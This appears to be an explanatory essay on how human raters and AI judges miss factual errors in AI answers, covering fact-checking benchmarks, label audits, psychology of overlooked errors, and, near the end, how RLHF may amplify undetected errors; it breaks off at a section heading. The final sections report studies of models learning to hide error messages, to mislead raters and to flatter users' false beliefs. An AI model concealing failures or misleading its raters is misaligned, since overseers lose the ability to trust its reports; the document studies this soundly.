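A biography scores 60% if 21 of its 35 claims are supported. ChatGPT averaged 58.3%, the older InstructGPT 42.5%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. Two freelancers checked a tenth of the biographies and agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims, depending on the system.

"Supported" here means supported by Wikipedia, so a true claim fails if Wikipedia doesn't mention it. Min and colleagues chose this definition because sources conflict and readers trust different ones. They reviewed 30 of PerplexityAI's claims that the freelancers had marked as not supported. Seven of these verdicts required reading a whole page, often to notice that it lacked something it should have contained if the claim were true. Another three were the freelancers' mistakes. In one, a freelancer rejected the claim that Zamfir Arbore had been on the staff of the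 newspaper *Românul*. Wikipedia's page on the newspaper lists him, but his own page doesn't mention it.

### SAFE and 16,000 claims

In 2024 Google DeepMind introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, in which a language model does the checking with Google Search. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, describe how it works:

1. The model splits the answer into atomic claims.
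2. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", for example, needs the name of the film.
3. It discards claims that are irrelevant to the question.
4. It writes a search query for each remaining claim and reads the results, by default five times.
5. It decides whether the results support the claim.

SAFE agreed with human raters on 72% of about 16,000 claims, according to Maginative's *Google DeepMind's New Research Shows LLMs Can Outperform Humans in Fact-Checking*. In a random sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76, according to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*. If the sample is typical, the raters were wrong and SAFE right on

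0.28 × 0.76 ≈ 0.21,

or about 21% of all the claims, and SAFE was wrong on about 7%. Because the sample was small, chance alone could put the first figure anywhere from about 19% to 24%. If every verdict on which they agreed was correct, SAFE's accuracy was 93% and the raters' was 79%.

DeepMind's researchers called this performance superhuman. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of such claims, replied that "superhuman" might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker, according to VentureBeat. The article adds that DeepMind would need to compare SAFE with expert fact-checkers to justify the word. One study has since tested 15 models against professional verdicts, asking them to predict how PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had rated more than 6,000 political claims. The models struggled, though curated evidence could help them, according to Stanford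 Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. But they had to choose among six ratings from "True" to "Pants on Fire", which is harder than deciding whether a source supports a date of birth.

### What the raters got wrong

The 21% combines the raters' misses with their false alarms, so it is not a miss rate. SAFE's comparison appears to have reused the FActScore labels, since the averages that Min and colleagues report imply about 17,000 claims, close to SAFE's 16,000. If so, all the claims came from biographies, and the raters may have raised many false alarms because they had to rely on Wikipedia while SAFE could search the whole web.

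Zhao and colleagues give the example of a biography of Lanny Flaherty that correctly says Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. The film's Wikipedia page confirms this, but Flaherty's page doesn't. A rater told to use Flaherty's page would mark the claim as not supported, while SAFE would probably find the director's name and approve it. An adjudicator who asked whether the claim was true would side with SAFE, even though the rater had followed the instructions and missed no error.

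The result therefore also depends on the adjudicator's sources. Adjudicators who search the web, as SAFE does, will correct the raters wherever Wikipedia has a gap, but they may also repeat SAFE's mistakes when a search result is misleading.

Zhao and colleagues identify several causes of such mistakes. Google's results are short extracts that often lack context. Repeated searches return many of the same results and add irrelevant text, which can distract the model. The step that discards irrelevant claims sometimes removes relevant ones. SAFE took nearly half an hour to check one answer when it processed the claims one at a time. It cost about 50 cents per answer, compared with the $4 that Min and colleagues paid freelancers for each biography.

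### Raters who could search the web

Zhao and colleagues also had three raters with full internet access independently judge 786 claims from biographies. Their agreement was fairly high (Fleiss' kappa was 0.77), and the majority verdict served as the reference label. The table compares three automatic methods with that verdict. BAFE, the researchers' own method, checks Wikipedia first and makes one Google search if the claim isn't there.

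| Method | Where it looks | Agreement with raters | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, automatic version | Wikipedia | 70% | $0.02 |
| SAFE | Google, five searches per claim | 84% | $0.49 |
| BAFE | Wikipedia, then one Google search | 89% | $0.07 |

SAFE's 84% is well above the 72% in DeepMind's comparison. Many of the earlier disagreements may have arisen because the raters had only Wikipedia, which would help explain the gap, but the raters and the claims also differed.

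This study can't show who was right when SAFE and the raters disagreed, because it counted every disagreement as SAFE's mistake. DeepMind's comparison counted 76% of the sampled disagreements as the raters' mistakes. Some of the remaining 16% in the newer study could also be mistakes by the three raters, but nobody checked who was right.

SAFE probably raised a good number of false alarms here. In the same study, BAFE found that 90.5% to 94.5% of the claims in GPT-4o's biographies were supported, depending on the length of the biography. If the 786 claims were similar, at most about 9.5% of them were false. SAFE disagreed with the raters on 15.5%, so at least 6% of the claims were accepted by the raters but rejected by SAFE. Approving every claim would have matched the raters' judgments more often than any of the three methods did.

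### Checking the labels again

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) looked for mistakes in labels that other researchers already used. They took 160 examples from each of four datasets in which people had judged whether a short text was consistent with a source passage. Four language models judged the examples again, using several versions of the instructions, and the researchers combined the results into one verdict per example. Two of the researchers then examined every example where the verdict differed from the original label, without seeing the verdict or the label.

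| Dataset | AI disagreed with the label | Label was wrong | AI was right when they disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (MNBM) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| Dialogue (BEGIN) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| Fact verification (VitaminC) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| Paraphrases (PAWS) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

The last column is the third divided by the second. Over all four datasets, the AI was right in about 84 of 182 disagreements, or 46%, so the human label was right slightly more often. But when the models were more than 95% confident, the label was wrong in over two-thirds of the disagreements. For example, one passage described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016. The sentence "She is the nominee in 2016" was labeled inconsistent with the passage, but the models gave a 98% probability that it was consistent.

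These results differ from SAFE's partly because the human raters and the AI judges both had the source passage, so neither could gain an advantage by searching more widely.

Nahum and colleagues also had three crowd raters on Mechanical Turk judge each of 400 examples. Their agreement was barely better than chance (Fleiss' kappa was 0.07). The two researchers scored 0.49 before they discussed their differences, even though they judged only disputed examples. GPT-4 scored 0.71, but this measures only how consistent it was when the researchers reworded the instructions. The crowd raters had minimal qualifications, and the researchers acknowledge that trained raters might do better.

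In many disagreements, neither side is clearly right. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) took 1,749 examples from 14 datasets and inspected 344 in which at least one of four AI models disagreed with the human label. They concluded that the label was wrong in 117 cases and the AI in 68. They classified the other 159, nearly half, as ambiguous. In one, the passage mentioned "United" and the statement being checked against it mentioned the "Red Devils". Both can mean the football club Manchester United, so the AI accepted the statement, but a reader who didn't know the nickname might not.

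Excluding ambiguous cases, the human label was wrong in 63% of the inspected disagreements. However, the selection favoured the AI, because people inspected a disagreement only if three AI judges had approved the reasoning behind the AI's verdict. This filter removed about half of the disputed examples. Even among those that remained, the two people inspecting each case initially agreed only 52% of the time.

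Huang and colleagues, whose agent helped experts audit research reports, also tested it on older datasets. Experts re-examined 30 of its disagreements with the labels in ExpertQA, a dataset of answers to specialist questions, without knowing which verdict was the agent's. Huang and colleagues report that the experts sided with the agent in 28. On SciFact, the scientific dataset that contained the mistaken CHEK2 label, the experts could settle 10 disagreements and sided with the agent in only 4. The agent can therefore look far better or worse than people, depending on the labels it is compared with.

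### What annotators miss when they hurry

Time limits are one possible reason for mistakes in human labels. The *FEVER* dataset allows a comparison, although people rather than models wrote its 185,445 short claims. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) trained annotators to decide whether Wikipedia supported or refuted each claim and to select the sentences that showed it, and advised them to spend no more than two or three minutes per claim. More experienced annotators then redid 1% of the data with no suggested time limit, and searched Wikipedia for every sentence that could serve as evidence.

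Of the sentences the ordinary annotators selected, 95.4% were in the fuller set, but they found only 72.4% of that set. One sentence is often enough for a verdict, so this doesn't mean they missed 28% of the false claims. For the claim that Akshay Kumar is an actor, the unhurried annotator added 34 sentences, most of them about films he had been in. When the researchers checked 227 claims themselves, they found only four with the wrong verdict.

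So hurried annotators overlooked evidence but rarely reached the wrong conclusion. That is encouraging for claims of about nine words on well-known subjects, but less so for difficult claims, where the overlooked sentence might be the one that refutes them. The annotators were also trained, unlike most of Nahum's crowd raters.

Some verdicts depend on a rule about what counts as proof. For example, Wikipedia might call Shakira a Colombian singer when the claim is that she is Canadian. Thorne and colleagues told annotators to answer that there wasn't enough information in this case, because she could have two nationalities. An AI judge that marked the claim false would disagree with the label, though many people would consider its verdict reasonable.

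### Which errors AI judges miss

Tests with planted errors can reveal mistakes that people and AI both overlook, which re-examining their disagreements can't do. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, had GPT-4o write pairs of answers to 2,092 questions, one correct and one with a single planted error. Seven AI judges saw each pair in both orders and chose the better answer. Most did very well, so the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to make a harder set of 139 pairs. The table gives the results on that set for all pairs, the 39 pairs with an invented fact, and the 30 pairs in which one answer left out a necessary qualification.

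| AI judge | All pairs | Invented fact | Missing qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76% | 81% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 72% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 67% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% | 77% | 33% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68% | 56% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 42% | 37% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 27% | 52% |

On missing qualifications, five of the seven judges, including the best overall, scored below the 50% expected from guessing. An answer without its qualification is simpler and more definite, which may have led judges to choose it. But with only 30 pairs, most of these scores are compatible with guessing. GPT-4o-mini's 27% on invented facts is too low to be chance, so it seems to have favored the false version, perhaps because the invention added detail. Litvak's AI reviewers had similar trouble with omissions in psychology papers.

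The order of the answers also affected the verdicts. Sonnet 4.5 chose correctly in both orders for 71% of the pairs, and its average accuracy over the two orders was 76%. This implies that swapping the answers changed its verdict on about 10% of pairs. The same calculation gives about 25% for GPT-4o-mini. These judges are models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

How well AI judges catch a factual error also depends on its form. *ReFACT* (2025) tested models on scientific answers in which a statement had been negated or a term replaced with a wrong one. GPT-4o located 66% of the negations but only 47% of the replaced terms. It correctly told the true answer from the false one 60% of the time.

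AI judges can also overlook changes in certainty. Suppose a message reads "Rumour has it that the office is moving in May", and an AI assistant stores this as "The office is moving in May". The stored version keeps the event and the date but presents a rumour as fact. In *FACTWASH* (2026), a person flagged 20 rewrites like this as misleading, and an AI judge with the same instructions missed 14 of them, often explaining that the rewrite preserved the core fact. The judge rarely flagged a harmless rewrite, so a developer who checked only for false alarms would have thought it excellent. A stronger model missed fewer, but the result depends on one person's labels and one set of instructions.

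More searching would not fix many of these errors. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) traced an AI fact-checker's mistakes through each stage of its work. When the evidence was easy to find, the fact-checker had all of it in 56 of its 62 errors on claims with known evidence. With larger collections of documents, the main problem became missing evidence. The evidence was absent from the collection in 37 cases, present but not found in 28, and fully recovered in 20.

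### False alarms by AI judges

Li and colleagues' judges had to choose between two answers, so the results don't show how often AI judges reject correct claims. CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than contractors did but also invented more problems, and there is no reason to assume that AI fact-checkers avoid this error.

Two automatic checkers can disagree widely about the same text. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) tested 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, a search tool that summarises what people post on Reddit. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact verification, flagged 28.8% of the claims as unsupported, while a general language model flagged 11.0%. Both flagged 8.7%, so they disagreed on 22.4% of the claims. Unless a disputed claim was ambiguous, one of the checkers was wrong about it. Depending on which was usually right, either MiniCheck raised hundreds of false alarms or the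 general model missed most of the unsupported claims.

*SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges. Their more common mistake was accepting wrong answers, which made up 60% to 65% of the errors by the three best judges. These percentages don't show how often the judges missed a wrong answer, since they also depend on how many wrong answers the judges saw. In competition mathematics, the judges sometimes rejected a correct solution because it used unusual notation or an unfamiliar method.

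Counting false alarms is difficult when errors are planted. Suppose a researcher plants the wrong birthplace in a source, and a model's answer avoids it but gets the birth year wrong. If the judge flags the answer, an automatic count will record a false alarm, although the judge found a real error. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) separates these cases by having the flagged answers read by people, who also record when a judge correctly rejects an answer but gives the wrong reason.

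### True claims about two different people

If they check each claim separately, even a careful rater or a perfect AI judge will miss the error when an answer mixes facts about two people with the same name. Two men called Dick Hanley have Wikipedia pages. One was a swimmer born in 1936, and the other was known for American football and died in 1970. Asked for a biography of Dick Hanley, the model Llama-13b-chat described a single man, born in 1936 and dead in 1970, who never existed. The biography still gets a FActScore of 100%, because Wikipedia supports each date for one of the two men.

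Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, collected 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia, and had models write biographies from retrieved Wikipedia passages. To detect biographies that combined facts about different people, they changed how claims are checked by first grouping those that a reader would take to be about the same person. They then found the Wikipedia page that best fit each group and checked every claim in the group against that page alone.

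Suppose a biography makes ten true claims, six about the swimmer and four about the other man, but presents them all as being about one person. The original method gives it 10/10, while the new one matches all ten claims to the swimmer's page and gives it 6/10.

Three freelancers scored 300 biographies both ways, 100 from each model.

| Model | Each claim checked separately | Claims checked as one person's biography |
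|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama looks more accurate than Tulu when each claim is checked separately, but less accurate when the claims have to fit one person. Chiang and Lee found that Llama copied sentences from the passages more faithfully, while Tulu was better at not mixing up different people. The names were chosen to cause confusion, so accuracy would drop much less for ordinary biographies. Citations don't prevent the problem, because each sentence can link to a real page that supports it even when the pages are about different people.

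An automatic version of the new method caught only part of the problem. It put Llama's score at 86.4%, about 9 points below its own claim-by-claim score. When people did the checking, the drop was 16 points.

Clear instructions can prevent some of these mistakes. In the human audit for *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), annotators had to treat evidence about another person with the same name as neither supporting nor contradicting a claim. They also saw the sentence each claim came from and the sentences around it. This context would help them notice a biography that merged two people, but they still judged each claim separately and not whether the claims fitted together.

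Splitting an answer can also remove the link between two facts. *VeriFact* (2025) reports that when people checked 451 claims extracted by SAFE, 12.7% were incomplete, and that SAFE left out about one claim per answer. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, so if splitting the sentence removes the word "because", the judge will approve everything that remains.

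## Why do people read past errors they could have caught?

People sometimes accept statements that contradict what they already know, so training and better sources won't prevent every miss. Psychologists have studied this for decades, mostly with trivia questions, short stories and pictures. Few of their experiments used AI answers, so much of what we can conclude from them about raters is inference.

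### The Moses illusion

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", even if they know that the ark was Noah's. When Erickson and Mattson demonstrated this in 1981, they warned participants that some questions might be impossible to answer, and counted only people who knew the relevant facts. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that participants still answered 52.3% of the faulty questions as if nothing were wrong. In a second experiment, participants judged whether statements such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the ark" were true, and accepted 26.5% of the false ones. The lower figure is probably the better guide for raters, because judging a statement is closer to their work than answering a question.

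Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether people notice a wrong name in a question but answer anyway to be helpful. They gave 200 crowd workers 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them faulty, and always offered the option "This question can't be answered in this form". On average, participants chose it for 6.5 of the 20 faulty questions and 0.5 of the 20 sound ones. The researchers then asked directly for each correct name or term. Even when participants knew it, they had answered the faulty question as if it were sound 52% of the time.

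Speckmann and Unkelbach favour an explanation called partial matching, in which readers stop comparing a sentence with what they remember once enough of it fits. The ark and the pairs of animals fit the story of Noah, and Moses is also a figure from the Hebrew Bible, so readers miss the wrong name. Nixon doesn't fit, and the illusion disappeared when Erickson and Mattson used his name instead.

Büttner (2002) collected the results of two decades of these experiments in *Moses and the Ark*. The table shows how often participants accepted the faulty wording in three of them. Each row comes from a different experiment, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

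| What the researchers varied | Accepted more often | Accepted less often |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness in meaning of the wrong name to the right one | Close: 29% | Less close: 16% |
| Word that the sentence emphasised | Another word: 34% | The wrong word: 9% |
| Instructions | Balance speed and accuracy: 33% | Put accuracy first: 18% |

Studying the relevant facts just before the task made little difference. In Reder and Kusbit's experiment, participants who did so missed the error in 31% of the faulty questions, compared with 35% for the others. The illusion also extends beyond names. Barton and Sanford asked where the survivors of an accident should be buried. Between 26% and 46% of people noticed the problem when the accident was a plane crash, depending on the wording, and between 73% and 93% when it was a bicycle crash. Burial fits a plane crash well enough that many readers overlooked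 the word "survivors".

Partial matching predicts that raters of AI answers will miss a wrong name, place or technical term from the same field as the right one, especially when it isn't part of the sentence's main point, and that they will overlook a false assumption in the user's question. Both predictions are inferences. The closest measured result comes from *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), in which 419 Prolific participants judged answers with no invented content, a little or a lot. Participants rated the answers with minor inventions as more truthful than those with major ones. However, some of them may not have known the facts, in which case the result isn't a Moses illusion.

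Experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos also caught small errors less often than large ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), they objected to 29% of planted errors that were two points off, 41% that were three points off and 55% that were four points off. Their false alarm rate was 10%.

The basketball raters caught most of the names that researchers had swapped for a teammate's, but they had a table of correct figures and finding errors was their only job, so their success is weak evidence against the prediction. In an experiment by Kamas, Reder and Ayers that Büttner lists, people caught 62% of faulty questions when they only had to look for faults, and 40% when they also had to answer the questions. A rater who judges tone, format and helpfulness along with accuracy is more like the second group.

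### Knowledge neglect

People also sometimes accept a statement that contradicts what they know and later repeat it, which psychologists call knowledge neglect. *More than true or false* describes a study of this by Fazio and colleagues, who asked people simple questions, such as which ocean is the largest. Two weeks later, the same people read stories that got some of these facts wrong in plausible ways, and then answered the questions again. Someone who says "the Pacific" in the first test and gives the story's wrong ocean in the second had the knowledge to reject the error and didn't use it.

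*More than true or false* also describes Brashier and Marsh's account of how people judge truth without deliberate checking. They rely on how often statements are true in general, how easily the text reads, and whether it agrees with what is prominent in their memory at the time. The first two cues favor modern chatbots, since most of their statements are true and their prose is smooth. The third can also make an error seem true if it agrees with the answer's opening paragraphs, which are still fresh in the rater's mind.

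This suggests that raters will accept a plausible false fact that a fluent, mostly correct answer mentions in passing. Crowd raters missed more errors in assertive answers, but nobody checked whether they knew the facts, so we can't tell whether they failed to use their knowledge or lacked it. Knowledge neglect might also affect comparisons. A rater who reads the same wrong date in two answers may take the second as confirmation of the first, although none of these experiments tested that.

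### When errors are rare

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it rarely appears. Researchers call this the prevalence effect. Airport screeners look for weapons that almost never appear, and radiologists who screen for breast cancer in North America find three or four cases per 1,000 women. In 2005, when Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of pictures containing the target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The effect differs from the older finding that people on watch miss brief signals, because here the picture stays in view until the searcher decides to move on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains. A rater can likewise keep an answer open for as long as the task allows.

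Reading past errors may partly be a sensible response to experience. Suppose a rater feels some doubt about 40% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones. If 50 of 100 answers are wrong, the rater will on average doubt 20 wrong answers and 5 correct ones, so 80% of the doubts are justified. If only 2 of 100 are wrong, the rater will on average doubt 0.8 wrong answers and 9.8 correct ones, so fewer than 8% of the doubts are justified. A rater who checks these doubts and keeps finding nothing will probably stop checking.

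Raters may also miss errors because their attention drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering thoughts. Raters who dismiss their doubts need a reason to take them seriously, but that may not help raters whose minds wander, because they may never have had the doubt.

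*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that people often have useful doubts. It analyses an experiment in which students classified pictures of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, although they knew the percentage in advance. Taking a majority vote slightly increased the miss rate. By the same calculation as for the basketball raters, a majority vote among three independent people would cut a 30% miss rate to 22% but raise a 70% miss rate to 78%. Adding raters to a majority vote therefore raises the miss rate for any kind of error that most individuals miss.

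In a second experiment, 290 people on a medical crowd-work platform labelled cells of which 20% were cancerous. Some gave yes-or-no answers and others estimated a probability. The majority verdict of nine yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Epping and colleagues corrected the probability estimates with the formula

ln(q / (1 − q)) = α ln(p / (1 − p)) + β,

where p is the original estimate, q is the corrected one, and α and β come from pictures with known answers. If α and β are both 1, for example, an estimate of 30% becomes 54%, which changes a "no" into a "yes". After they corrected both the individual estimates and the average of nine, the group missed only about 9% of the cancerous cells, with about 3% false alarms. The participants had apparently noticed something about many of these cells, but not enough to call them cancerous.

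It's unclear how far this applies to text. In the nearest test, Sawyer and Hancock had 33 students handle emails of which 1%, 5% or 20% were malicious, and the students found the threats harder to spot when they were rarer, according to the security company Kaspersky. None of the experiments described here varied how often AI answers contain errors. A simple, direct test would mix the same 20 faulty answers with 20 correct ones for some raters and with 980 for others.

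If the effect does apply, raters will miss a larger share of every kind of error as models improve, especially the kinds that have become rare, such as an invented reference among many genuine ones. Studies with frequent errors, such as the basketball studies and those in which half the answers are wrong, would then underestimate the miss rate in ordinary rating work.

The effect is hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues later tried several remedies, including pairing searchers and forcing slower responses. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but they also raised false alarms. Epping and colleagues found the same trade-off when they made half of the feedback pictures cancerous and left the pictures without feedback unchanged. A rating project could regularly give raters answers with planted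 errors and tell them what they missed, but it should expect more false alarms.

### Time and effort

Very short deadlines probably cause people to miss errors they would catch with more time. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people rely more on an AI system's suggestion when they have little time to decide. But the benefit of extra time seems to shrink quickly. In *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024), a paper on crowd workers who label images, accuracy improved less and less as the time limit grew, and the paper suggests that people may get some images wrong however long they look.

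Extra time should help raters catch some errors more than others. Opening a citation or redoing a calculation takes minutes, so a tight time limit should mainly make raters miss errors that need such checks. More reading time would help less with a Moses-type error, because the reader doesn't know there is anything to look for. This is an inference, since none of these studies varied how much time raters of AI answers had.

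Some evidence comes from fact-checkers who had time to search. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 Prolific raters with full web access judged sentences written by Google's Gemini models. They averaged about 2.4 minutes per sentence, and 75.1% of their verdicts matched the reference labels. The rest include missed errors, false alarms, and cases where raters said they couldn't tell.

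Beck and colleagues directly tested the effect of effort by asking 2,784 people to review greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Some participants only had to flag wrong figures, while others also had to correct them. The second group accepted more wrong figures. Everyone could check the figures against the table, but reporting an error took the second group more work. A project that requires a written explanation for every fault may therefore receive fewer reports of faults, especially those that take a paragraph to explain. Code reviewers' short reports would fit this explanation, though nobody has shown that effort was the cause.

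### Pay

Paying people for correct answers has done little to reduce these errors. Speckmann and Unkelbach paid some students 30 cents for each correct answer and deducted 30 cents for each wrong one, so they could earn up to €12 on top of a flat €4. Over two experiments with 613 students, those with no incentive fell for 8.9 of the 20 faulty questions, and those with the highest incentive fell for 7.8. The incentive made students more cautious but hardly better at seeing the error. Correct rejections rose only from 8.8 to 9.1, and more than half of the drop in errors came from students choosing "don't know", which carried no deduction.

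Studies of tasks closer to rating found similar results. Performance bonuses had no consistent effect in Beck and colleagues' experiment, and an accuracy bonus made no significant difference to Jain and colleagues' raters on the sentences where their AI checker's confidence was lowest. Earlier findings on crowd work are mixed. Visual search may be an exception, since *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that reward reduces the prevalence effect.

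A bonus also can't reward accuracy unless the project can measure it. In *Real-World Summarization*, only 24% of crowd workers passed an attention check designed to be simple and visible, even though passing earned them a bonus. Many of those who failed were presumably not reading closely. Such checks will not detect a careful reader who accepts "Moses". Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend test items that look like ordinary tasks and have nearly certain answers. These items revealed more about how annotators worked than standard attention checks did.

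### Warnings

A general warning can help people catch errors, but they still miss many. After Nahar and colleagues warned participants that answers might be inaccurate, the participants detected invented content better, and their belief in the genuine answers didn't fall significantly. This suggests they became more discerning as well as more suspicious. Erickson and Mattson's participants knew that some questions might be faulty but still fell for about half of the faulty ones.

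Raters may miss errors because they don't know where to look. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people used an AI system's answers to make decisions and could check them online. When the system gave no sign of its uncertainty, they checked wrong answers no more than right ones, so the errors alone did not make them suspicious. When the system showed its uncertainty about the whole answer, they reported searching the web for 51% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones. Showing uncertainty about particular relations between facts also led them to check wrong answers more. Marking uncertainty word by word made no significant difference.

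Such cues depend on the system being less certain when it is wrong. An error that the system states with full confidence gets no mark, and raters may then check it less than they would without the cues. Jain and colleagues found that raters relied too much on an AI assistant when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but judged more appropriately when it showed only search results and quotations from the sources.

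## Does training on ratings make the surviving errors harder to see?

If raters reliably catch some kinds of error and miss others, RLHF should remove the errors they catch and leave the rest. The model would make fewer mistakes, but people would overlook a larger share of those that remain.

An invented example shows how this could work. Out of every 100 answers, a model gives 60 correct ones, 20 with an obvious error and 20 with a subtle error. Raters miss 10% of the obvious errors and 90% of the subtle ones, so the reward model learns to give 1 to correct answers and subtle errors, and 0 to obvious errors. In the standard idealised account of RLHF, training multiplies each answer's probability by

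e^(βr)

and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the answer's score and β is how strongly training favours high scores. If β is 2.3, the factor is about 10 for a score of 1.

| Kind of answer | Score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 60% | 73.2% |
| Obvious error | 0 | 20% | 2.4% |
| Subtle error | 1 | 20% | 24.4% |

Errors fall from 40% of answers to about 27%, but the share of errors that raters miss rises from 50% to 83%. Subtle errors become more common only because obvious ones become rarer, not because the model has learned to deceive anyone, and there are still three correct answers for every subtle error. The outcome is worse if raters prefer subtle errors to correct answers, perhaps because the wrong answers sound more assertive. If subtle errors scored 1.5, the same training would make them about half of all answers.

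### When the argument holds

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove when this kind of training makes a behaviour more common. They study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but the theorem also covers other behaviours. If a share p of answers shows the behaviour before training, that share changes by

p(1 − p)(m1 − m0) / Z,

where m1 is the average of e^(βr) among answers with the behaviour, m0 is the average among the rest, and Z is the average over all answers. For the subtle errors above, this gives 0.2 × 0.8 × (10 − 7.75) / 8.2, or about 0.044, which is the rise from 20% to 24.4%.

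The change is zero if p is 0, so the model must already make the error sometimes. This seems a safe assumption for hard tasks, such as the competition problems in the study by McAleese and colleagues, where contractors struggled to tell correct programs from faulty ones. Answers with the error must also tend to score higher than the model's other answers, which requires raters to miss some kinds of error more than others. If they missed 30% of every kind, correct answers would still score highest and training would make every kind rarer.

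The theorem describes ideal training, which real algorithms only approximate. Under the theorem, the direction can also change as optimization gets stronger, because a few answers with extremely high scores can come to dominate.

Raters may also miss errors because they see only part of the work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. A rater who sees no error message can't tell whether the assistant left the system untouched or hid the message from a failed installation. If the rater is optimistic, a hidden failure scores better than a visible one, and the assistant learns through training to hide messages.

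Lang and colleagues prove that when RLHF goes wrong in this way, the assistant makes its work look better than it is, wastes effort trying to impress the rater, or both. They assume that unlimited comparisons are available and that the same events always look the same to the rater. The problem disappears if the rater knows exactly how the assistant behaves and reasons perfectly from that knowledge, but Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic.

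### A test with people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether people accept more wrong answers after training. They used two tasks:

- **Reading.** The model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The model was Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).
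- **Programming.** The model wrote a Python program for a competition-style problem. This model, Deepseek-Coder-7B, was about the same size. A program counted as correct if it passed all the problem's tests, of which there were 34 on average.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One learned from people's judgments of similar answers and arguments, and the other from general votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot, people had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The two-test reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

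The raters were 35 freelancers (mostly teachers, writers, editors and students) and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering. They had three minutes for each reading question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

After RLHF, raters approved more answers, although correctness barely changed. Correctness fell by 1.8 percentage points in the reading task with the general reward, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025). The table gives the other results. Wen and colleagues call the miss rate the "false positive rate" and calculate it only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

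| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Miss rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

With the specialised reading reward, the raters did worse than chance. Changes in approvals and wrong verdicts also suggest which mistakes increased, because accepting another wrong answer adds one to both counts, while rejecting another correct answer adds a wrong verdict but removes an approval. If correctness stayed the same, nearly all the new mistakes in programming came from accepting faulty programs, and in reading with the specialised reward, about 10.8 points of the increase in mistakes came from accepting wrong answers and 4.8 from rejecting correct ones.

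The raters tried at least as hard after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on reading questions in both cases, and on programs they spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of the raters, depending on the setting, made more mistakes after RLHF, so the result was not due to a few gullible people.

### The errors that raters accepted

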